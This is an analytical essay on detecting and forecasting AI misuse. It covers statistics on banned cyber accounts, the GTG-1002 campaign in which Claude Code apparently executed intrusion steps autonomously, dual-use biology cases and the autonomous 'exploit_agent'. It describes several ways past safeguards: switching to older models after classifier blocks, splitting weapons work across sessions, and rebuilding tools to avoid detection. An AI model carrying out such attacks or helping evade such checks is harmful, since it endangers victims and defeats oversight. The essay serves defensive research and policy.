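*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tries to turn individual cases into statistics by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more such accounts, but the researchers chose these because they knew enough about them to analyse the methods used.

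The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Their 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any of them is zero. Someone who had written working malware but had no known victim would score zero under that method. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead, so such a person can still score above zero. However, the score doesn't estimate expected harm, so a developer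 couldn't use it to compare the total damage from different kinds of misuse.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 of them used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network). These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues concluded that AI was helping attackers do more dangerous things without becoming more skilled. They acknowledged that better detection may also have contributed.

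A large enough improvement in detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose that riskier accounts always made up 33.5% of all accounts, and that Anthropic at first caught 10% of both riskier and low-risk accounts. If it later caught 25% of the riskier ones and still 10% of the others, riskier accounts would make up about 56% of the accounts it caught. That would be a big improvement for one year, but it is possible, since Anthropic built new detection tools for serious hacking during that time. The way the researchers chose accounts could have had a similar effect. If investigators began to write fuller notes on dangerous accounts, more of those accounts would have qualified for the study.

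Attackers' requests also changed. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware, fell by 8.6%. These changes fit the researchers' explanation but aren't independent support for it, because the figures come from the same selected accounts. The sample also can't support Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because it was chosen for its detail.

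Some methods that are common in real attacks, such as tampering with a company's cloud services, were scarce in the data. Attackers may not need AI for these methods, they may use another company's model, or Anthropic may have failed to notice them. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic described an attack of this kind, in which criminals started with a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, and gained full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

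### An espionage campaign that looked ordinary

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the highest possible score, 100. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the group's espionage campaign, which it considered state-sponsored. The group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues described it as the highest-risk actor that Anthropic had observed.

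GTG-1002 used an unremarkable number of techniques, 30 across 13 tactics. That is more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the study, the correlation between risk and the breadth of techniques was only 0.27, so breadth accounted for about 7% of the variation in risk scores. Skill made little difference to breadth. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

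GTG-1002 stood out for how much of the attack it handed over to Claude. It connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools, and Claude executed commands, stole credentials and decided what to do next. People stepped in only at a few key moments. ATT&CK had entries for the individual steps, but none for an AI system that chooses the steps and carries them out in sequence.

Two attackers who both scan a network, steal passwords and copy files have the same three entries in the ATT&CK catalogue, even if one types every command and the other names 30 targets and leaves the rest to an AI agent. All 13,873 observations in the study fitted an existing category, but this doesn't show that the catalogue was complete, because the researchers had extracted techniques from their summaries, and deciding what to do next isn't a technique.

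MITRE built its catalogue from methods that attackers had already used, so the missing entry shows how learning from past attacks can miss something new. A developer that prioritized accounts by the number of techniques they used would have had no reason to investigate GTG-1002 before dozens of less dangerous accounts.

However, Anthropic did catch the group, which counts against the strong claim. It is also developing ways to detect this sort of automation and has discussed changes to the catalogue with MITRE. One case therefore exposed a gap that could affect many others. The score of 100 is weaker evidence that Anthropic would catch the next such group, because it published the scoring method seven months after disclosing the campaign, when the researchers already knew which actor they would expect to rank highest.

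### Biology without a stated motive

An investigator who finds stolen passwords can usually tell that something is wrong. Biological research is much harder to judge, because the same experiment can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described five difficult cases, including the chikungunya platform.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan research on bird flu. The plan included studying mutations that help the virus adapt to mammals and spread through the air. About half of the people confirmed to have caught such viruses have died, but the viruses don't yet spread efficiently between people. This research could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if it arose naturally, but it could also help someone create a dangerous one. Labels in the data suggested that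 the research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones, which mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

The third case involved a reseller that gave more than a dozen customers access to Claude. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research would identify genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Removing such a gene can weaken a virus, which was the stated aim, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work.

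The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom components and built a system for optimising them, with the stated goal of developing painkillers and other medicines. The atlas also covered components that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, telling it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague. Anthropic's biology classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were specialists working on new molecules.

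Anthropic banned both of these accounts for using Claude from places where it doesn't offer the service. It wrote of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." So none of the five cases is confirmed misuse under Google DeepMind's definition, which requires intent. Outsiders can't easily judge the cases themselves, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists.

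Anthropic also searched for this kind of work more systematically. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both good and harm. The search is better evidence of frequency than the five cases because it covered a defined group and period. However, it included only activity Anthropic could link to those institutions, and Anthropic did not say how many of the efforts worried it.

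According to Anthropic, open malicious intent is often a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. A more capable actor knows that developers look for dangerous requests and can make its work look beneficial. The researchers doing the work may not know its real purpose. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that investigators do not see users announce a plan to kill everybody, as a comic-book villain might.

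If Anthropic is right, a record built from openly malicious requests will overrepresent amateurs. Suppose ten amateurs and ten professionals seek help with a weapon, and eight of the amateurs but only one of the professionals say what it is for. A filter that reacts to stated intent would flag eight amateurs and one professional, even though the professionals are much more likely to succeed.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. A scientist who never mentions harm isn't necessarily a sophisticated attacker, because innocent scientists don't mention it either. If ten of the million scientists using a model secretly work on weapons, a randomly chosen scientist who has stated no malicious aim has only about a one in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Investigators need other evidence, such as a false identity or a request to keep a toxin's description vague. Even that can be innocent, since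 a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may use a false identity just to get access to Claude.

### Old playbooks and autonomous attacks

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the attackers it had caught were adding AI to their existing methods. It found no evidence that they were using new tactics or that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. The attackers used ChatGPT to write phishing messages in several languages, fix code and speed up routine tasks. OpenAI's models had refused openly malicious requests, so most of the remaining requests could have been innocent in another context.

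In September 2026, Google reported that criminals had used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). In November, it announced what its analysts believed to be the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish without human involvement. The attackers used a system that Google named "exploit_agent" (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). When a software maker releases a security fix, the system works out what flaw the fix repairs, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw.

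The reports were published 11 to 13 months apart, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI's conclusion began to look dated almost immediately. In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen that used a language model while running, and Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

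The two companies also looked in different places. OpenAI could see what people did in ChatGPT, but said it could not independently verify what they did elsewhere. Google owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant can find traces of an attack whichever model the attackers used, and exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with others that ran locally. The Hacker News also reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of running an open-weight model on hacked cloud computers, where AI developers could not see it.

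OpenAI may also have found old playbooks because its investigators were looking for the habits of known groups. Security companies had already described activity that overlapped with two of the three hacking operations in its report. Trellix had linked similar activity to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, while Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking the other group. Investigators who search this way will mostly find known habits, whether nobody is inventing new methods or the inventors are escaping notice. GTG-1002 doesn't settle which was true of OpenAI, because it used Claude and OpenAI could not have seen it.

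Google's evidence has gaps too. Otto reports that the automated tools favored speed over stealth and left noisy traces. A quieter system could have run an attack earlier without anyone noticing, so the first autonomous attack Google found may not have been the first. Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them) in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many attackers used AI, and better detection would also raise the count.

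### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Sometimes a developer has the relevant record and still doesn't prevent the harm. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI had banned an account associated with the attacker.

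OpenAI said in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered telling the police but found no credible and imminent planning, which was the company's threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Logic, reported that the messages referred to gun violence and that OpenAI employees had discussed alerting the police. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to alert them.

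The strong claim is about misuse that never enters the record, but OpenAI had this account on record eight months before anyone died. It had logged and flagged the messages, recognised a violation and acted on it. A better classifier would not have changed the outcome if reviewers had applied the same threshold. The record was still incomplete, because OpenAI discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public, Global News reported.

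The shooting also shows that a developer can record a case without knowing how serious it is. In June 2025 the account was one of many that had broken the rules, and nobody could have labelled it a mass-killing case. A developer that ranks cases by the harm known at the time of the ban will put such an account near the bottom. GTG-1002 also looked ordinary, but because the catalogue had no entry for its most important feature. A search for serious misuse could have missed either account, even though both were already on record.

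Hindsight makes the decision whether to refer an account to police look easier than it was. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and one of those users later kills people. Referring all 10,000 would mean 9,999 reports about people who never carried out such an attack, and police would struggle to identify the one who would. Judging OpenAI's referral threshold fairly would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming.

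OpenAI has since changed its rules. It said it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today, The Logic reported. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI took these steps in response to a single case, after eight people had died.

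Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it failed to warn the police. It is less clear how much ChatGPT helped the attacker. Mother Jones described conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine did not describe its sources.

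### How investigators found hidden operations

Developers have caught people who were trying hard to hide what they were doing. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the company identified the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. The engineers returned to Claude within hours of a test launch to ask why it had failed, which is how Anthropic learned of the apparent failure.

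Governments, United Nations panels and other outside investigators have traditionally uncovered such programmes from recovered weapons and public sources. A developer can now see some of the work as it happens. Anthropic also caught GTG-20006, the Russian group that rebuilt its tools to avoid detection, and 16 accounts linked to Iranian security agencies. Cases like these are the best evidence that d can be substantial for severe, concealed misuse when investigators look specifically for it.

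Other discoveries depended on outside help or on mistakes by the people involved. A Chinese official's requests for help editing status reports revealed the "cyber special operations" against dissidents. In another surveillance operation, a user told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. A French-speaking cybercriminal exposed their own server's address and several access credentials. The table shows what helped investigators uncover or identify five operations, and what they still couldn't see.

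| Operation | What helped investigators | What they couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Missile software in Yemen | Anthropic's own search for weapons work | Most of the weapons programme |
| Toxin research for a national programme | Progress reports written with Claude | Whether anyone intended harm |
| Russian-speaking malware developers | The developers' own posts on Telegram | What they did with the code |
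| Phishing group tracked by Proofpoint and Volexity | An email address reportedly used for phishing | Whether it automated its attacks |
| exploit_agent | Victim data on a server used in the operation | Which group or state was responsible |

How investigators found a case can reveal more about what they are missing than the case itself does. If they catch careful groups only when the groups make a mistake, and one in ten does, they miss nine careful groups for each one they catch. Wald reasoned the same way about damaged planes, but here nobody knows what fraction of careful groups make mistakes. A case found through a deliberate search doesn't depend on a mistake, so it gives less reason to suspect that there are many undetected groups.

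A developer can also find an operation too late to stop it. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitored about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It ran on local AI models rather than Claude, so it kept working after the ban.

The published cases rule out the most extreme version of the strong claim, that severe and well-hidden misuse never reaches the record. They don't show whether such misuse is recorded less often than ordinary misuse, because the reports don't give the number of operations that escaped detection or consistently explain how investigators found the rest. Developers could narrow this gap by stating whether they had already caught each group that outsiders exposed. OpenAI's report names two overlaps with outside research, but two examples are far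 too few to estimate d.

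## Working out threats from attackers' goals

Threat modelling starts with something an attacker might want and works backwards to how an AI system could help. It can cover misuse that developers have never detected or that nobody has tried, because it doesn't depend on previous cases. But people have to imagine the right attacks and judge how likely they are, and they have a poor record of doing so.

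### From a feared harm to a warning sign

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the aim as identifying the most plausible paths to severe harm and how much damage each would do, so that a developer knows which of its model's abilities to worry about. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through one such path, in which a lone attacker uses AI to start an epidemic.

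The modeller first chooses a harm, in this case an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years, then lists who could cause it and might want to. Righetti considered only individuals and groups of up to five who act without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. They are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI could make a large difference to them. State programmes and larger groups would need separate threat models.

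Next, the modeller breaks the attack into steps and looks for the hardest ones. Righetti identified three: finding a virus that would cause an epidemic, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and carrying out the plan without getting caught. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said no single step would stop every attempt, and removing one would not make success certain.

For each hard step, the modeller asks what an AI system would have to do to make it easier. Righetti's threshold for laboratory skills is met if, in a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti estimated that if AI systems reached this threshold and could also help produce attack plans that experts judged satisfactory, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% without new safeguards. This sevenfold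 rise in risk is smaller than the elevenfold rise in the number of people able to make such a virus, partly because Righetti assumed that people with less training are less likely to try.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals Righetti's central estimate without help from such AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

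The last task is to choose safeguards and warning signs. For each threshold, a developer can set a matching score on a test of dangerous abilities. If its model scores lower, the developer can argue that the model couldn't provide the feared help and needs no safeguard against it. A higher score is the warning sign. This works only if the test measures the ability that attackers lack.

### An attack tree for payment fraud

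Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed drawing all the paths to an attacker's goal as a tree. The goal is at the top, and the branches below it are ways to achieve it. The attacker needs only one of the branches at an "or" node, but all of them at an "and" node.

If each step has a cost, an "or" node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an "and" node costs the sum of its branches. Schneier suggested that analysts could also use probabilities. At an "and" node they multiply. If an "or" node has two branches that succeed with probabilities p and q, and the attacker tries both, the chance that at least one works is

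1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a criminal wants a company to pay money into the wrong bank account. The criminal could either send a clerk a message that appears to come from a supplier with new bank details, or take over the account of an employee who can make payments. For either attack to work, the bank must also fail to stop the transfer. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | With AI and routine phone checks |
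|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk believes the message | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nobody checks with the supplier | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Deceiving the clerk works (and)** | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| The criminal gets a password | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The criminal passes a second login check | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Taking over an account works (and)** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **At least one route works (or)** | 0.079 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
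| The bank doesn't stop the payment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **The fraud succeeds (and)** | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.025 |

On the first route, the hardest step without AI is convincing the clerk. If AI makes this step much easier, the fraud becomes two and a half times as likely to succeed. The supplier check is then the hardest step, and a rule that staff must always phone the supplier brings the risk below its level without AI. If the AI developer's safeguards instead halved the chance of convincing the clerk, from 0.6 to 0.3, the fraud would succeed about 5.4% of the time, so the phone call reduces the risk more than the change to the model. A suitable warning sign would be a test in which clerks trusted AI-written messages as often as real ones.

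All of this assumes the steps are independent. If companies whose clerks believe such messages also tend to be the ones where nobody checks, the steps will tend to succeed together. Suppose nobody checks in 90% of the cases where the clerk believes the message, although the overall figure is still 30%. The first route would then work 18% of the time without AI, three times as often as in the table. An analyst can correct for this by using the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, but this requires knowing how the steps are related.

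An attack tree is useful even without numbers. Schneier drew one for reading messages encrypted with PGP, an email security program. The tree showed that the length of PGP's encryption keys, which people had argued about, hardly mattered, because reading the message off the user's screen or capturing the password was far easier. A record of only the attempts to break the encryption would not have shown this.

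### Plausibility, performance and observed use

An attack that looks possible on an attack tree can still be useless to an attacker. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, therefore divide the investigation of a threat into three stages. Investigators first ask whether a system can do the harmful task at all (plausibility), then how well it does the task, considering reliability, cost and the alternatives (performance), and finally whether anyone does it in practice (observed use).

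People often treat a result from the first stage as if it came from the second. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students got a chatbot to suggest four viruses that might cause a pandemic. The study attracted policymakers' attention, but it had not tested whether the chatbot was more help than a search engine. Follow-up studies that made this comparison had less clear results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found research in this area immature and often speculative, and called for a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it.

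A failure at the first stage is also hard to interpret. Researchers found that adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, so a model that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt. Testers can train the model to do the dangerous task. If it still fails, the ordinary version probably can't do it either. They can also add a safety margin by treating a model that comes close to passing as though it had passed.

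The third stage can be empty even when the first two are not. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators' offices replied to the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. A propagandist could therefore use AI to make it look as though many voters held an opinion. If nobody has ever caught a propagandist doing this, the third stage is empty.

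Propagandists may not think legislators' letters are worth the effort, or may already have a cheaper method, but some may be doing it successfully. An office that can't tell AI-written letters from real ones can't report them, so the result that makes the threat serious also lowers d, the probability of detection. A developer might notice one account writing thousands of letters, unless the propagandist used an open-weight model.

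Searching deliberately would produce better evidence than waiting for a case. If staff chose 1,000 letters at random and traced every one to a real voter, the rule of three would put the share of fakes below about 0.3%. That would be strong evidence against a large campaign in the offices searched, though a small one aimed at a few legislators could still go undetected.

When investigators find misuse, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what people used the system for, who they were and how often they did it. Researchers might expect terrorists to ask a model for chemical formulas, then find that the terrorists use it to plan the timing and location of an attack. The harm the researchers feared would be real, but they would have put the safeguard in the wrong place.

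### What biosecurity experts expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about AI and biological risk. They asked about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Seventy-eight percent of the experts had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

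The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

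The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The survey respondents had described a useful warning sign, but their median forecast of when it would appear was at least five years too late.

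Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial that measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices with lab work. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete three core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions, and virologists made the least accurate ones despite knowing the most about the work.

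The second survey also casts doubt on how well the virology test indicates risk. AI had already matched the virologists by then, so if respondents had agreed with the earlier experts, their median estimate for 2028 would have been about 1.5%. It was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who took part again after learning the trial's result. The surveys had different mixes of respondents and slightly different definitions of the outbreak, which may explain part of the gap. The first group may also have overestimated how closely a written test measures an attacker's chances in a laboratory.

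### The fears of 2018 and 2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) warned of AI threats to digital, physical and political security over roughly the next five years. These included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted deception.

AI-run cyberattacks arrived later than that, with GTG-1002's campaign in 2025 and exploit_agent in 2026. Propagandists also adopted AI, with mixed success. The record of language-model misuse helps little in judging fears about autonomous weapons, because a drone can run on software that no AI company monitors.

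Predicting these broad categories correctly was a modest achievement. A single competent phishing email written with AI would fulfill a forecast that people will use AI for cyberattacks, so the forecast gives developers little idea of which attacks to prepare for.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full version because it thought people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People still disagree about whether this lack of evidence means the caution was foolish or successful. Once the model was available to download, OpenAI could not see most of what people did with it.

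Everything on that list has since happened with other models, including spam written with GPT-3 and fake dating-app users played by Claude. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-3 were less successful.

In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic. Clark still thought that risks forecast by people who understand a technology will eventually materialise. But he thought people have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity, which is a big problem when they use imagined risks to justify policy. By 2024, training a model like GPT-2 from scratch cost about $20.

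The later cases fit Clark's description, but "at some point" is an easy standard to meet, because no amount of waiting could prove such a forecast wrong. A developer also needs to know the timing, scale and severity of misuse to compare expected losses. If it knows only that a kind of misuse will happen one day, it can't tell whether to build a safeguard this year.

### Mueller and the atomic terrorist

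Nuclear terrorism is a much older example of a threat that people anticipated without having seen a case. The political scientist John Mueller argues that analysts have greatly exaggerated the threat, and in a chapter published by the Cato Institute he lists warnings that did not come true. In 1995 Graham Allison, another political scientist, said there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade. In 2003 John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said there was a high probability that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction within two years. In 2004 Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade "more likely than not".

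No terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb, but this doesn't quite refute Allison, who attached conditions to both forecasts. The first applied only "in the absence of a determined program of action" and the second only "on the current path". Governments later spent billions of dollars on nuclear security, so defenders can say that the warnings worked, while critics can say that there was never much danger. To settle this, Allison would have had to state how much action was enough.

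Breaking the attack into steps hasn't produced agreement either. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) compares estimates based on similar chains of steps. Matthew Bunn put the risk at 29% over a decade, or about 3.4% a year, while Mueller put it at about one in three billion a year. Downes and Hobbs treat Allison's "more likely than not" as an annual figure, but it referred to a decade. That is about 7% a year, still about 200 million times Mueller's estimate.

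A long list of required steps can make almost any attack look impossible. According to a University of Ottawa paper by Kwok, Mueller draws on an analysis in which terrorists must complete 20 steps without failing any. The whole plan has about a one-in-a-million chance of success if each step has a 50% chance, but a 12% chance if each step has a 90% chance. Treating the steps as independent also makes success look too unlikely, because a group skilled enough to complete the first ten is probably better than average at the rest.

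There is often little evidence for each step. Bunn estimated that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market would succeed 20% of the time, based on two groups that had tried and failed. Downes and Hobbs concluded that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that models are better used to find where analysts disagree. If one analyst gives a step a 50% chance of success and another gives it 90%, they at least know to investigate that step.

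Exaggerating threats also does harm. Mueller argues that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped cause a war in which more than 100,000 people died. A reply to the sceptics from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, as saying that the thought of terrorists with nuclear weapons keeps every senior leader awake. His remark shows that many officials took the threat seriously, but it is weak evidence that they were right to.

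### Vivid threats and missing ones

People's fears don't reliably follow the size of a danger. Mueller (2015), in *The Dangers of Alarmism*, observes that Americans have stayed calm about genetically modified food while becoming very wary of nuclear power, and that the French see both very differently. Threat modelling can make this mismatch worse. A scenario has to be detailed before anyone can analyse it, and the details make it easier to picture, even though each extra detail that must be true makes it less likely.

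Threat models can also miss the threat that emerges. In the 1980s, American government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, criminals instead used encryption to hide activities such as sharing images of child sexual abuse. One cause of such mistakes is analysts' tendency to assume that an opponent will do what they would do in the opponent's place.

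Schneier's remedy is to give the attack tree to somebody else, ask what is missing, and repeat this over several months if necessary. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest consulting experts in different fields and studying past misuse of similar technology. Studying past misuse makes anticipation depend partly on the record, so the people building the threat model are also less likely to think of a kind of misuse that nobody has recorded.

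### Making predictions that can fail

Years without a catastrophe barely help anyone choose between two small estimates of its risk. If one expert puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, it would take about 247 years without such an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Predictions about the steps towards a catastrophe can be proved wrong much sooner than predictions of the catastrophe itself. Experts in one survey expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. The survey had named a test, a score and a date, so it was clear within months that they were wrong. The prediction that 27% of novices would succeed was just as clearly wrong. The first mistake is a reason to prepare earlier, and the second is a reason to worry less about novices using mid-2025 models, so checking such predictions doesn't always favour pessimists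 or optimists.

For this to work, forecasters have to say in advance how a result would change their estimate. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a later trial gives that result, forecasters who don't raise their estimates will have to explain why.

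The absence of warning signs can also be evidence against a threat. If Allison had named the theft of enough uranium for a bomb as a sign that an attack was approaching, readers could have checked for it each year. According to Mueller, all the known thefts of highly enriched uranium totaled far less than a bomb requires, and none of the thieves had a buyer waiting. But Downes and Hobbs note that countries report such thefts to the International Atomic Energy Agency voluntarily, so some may be missing from its database.

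## Experiments and forecasts that need no incident

Researchers can often test a threat model's claims before anyone attempts the attack. They can measure how likely an AI model is to give a dangerous answer, whether its answers help a person carry out the dangerous task, and how far it gets when it attacks a practice target on its own. These results don't depend on catching anyone, because the researchers set up every attempt themselves and see how it ends.

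### Rare answers in a small test

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, then release it to users who send billions. If the model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests, the test will probably miss it, but users will get such answers regularly. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, behaviour that nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release because people use the models so much.

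By the rule of three, a developer would need 300,000 answers without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that precise estimates of such rare failures require a prohibitively large number of model runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it the next time. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Two requests with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000 will both look safe to a tester who tries each once, but the second is 100 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

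Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the maximum grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. About one of n requests should reach Q(n), so they use it as the forecast for the maximum among those requests.

To calculate it, they first turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

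ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The score can be any number, so a line drawn through the scores can be extended indefinitely without predicting a probability above 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed that their scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If so, the share of requests with a score above ψ, written S(ψ), shrinks exponentially at the top of the range, and its logarithm follows a straight line:

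log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. The researchers supported their choice of a straight line by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training. They did not prove that scores must behave this way, so the case for the line depends on how well it predicts.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, a share 1/n of requests reaches Q(n), so putting 1/n into the equation gives the score to expect among n requests:

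ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The last step turns this score back into a probability, Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

### A small worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests for help making a poison. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. So one request in 1,000 reached a probability of one in 10,000, and one in 100 reached at least one in a million. These two points are enough to draw a line, though a real forecast would use all ten. The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52.

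| Number of requests | Score | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |

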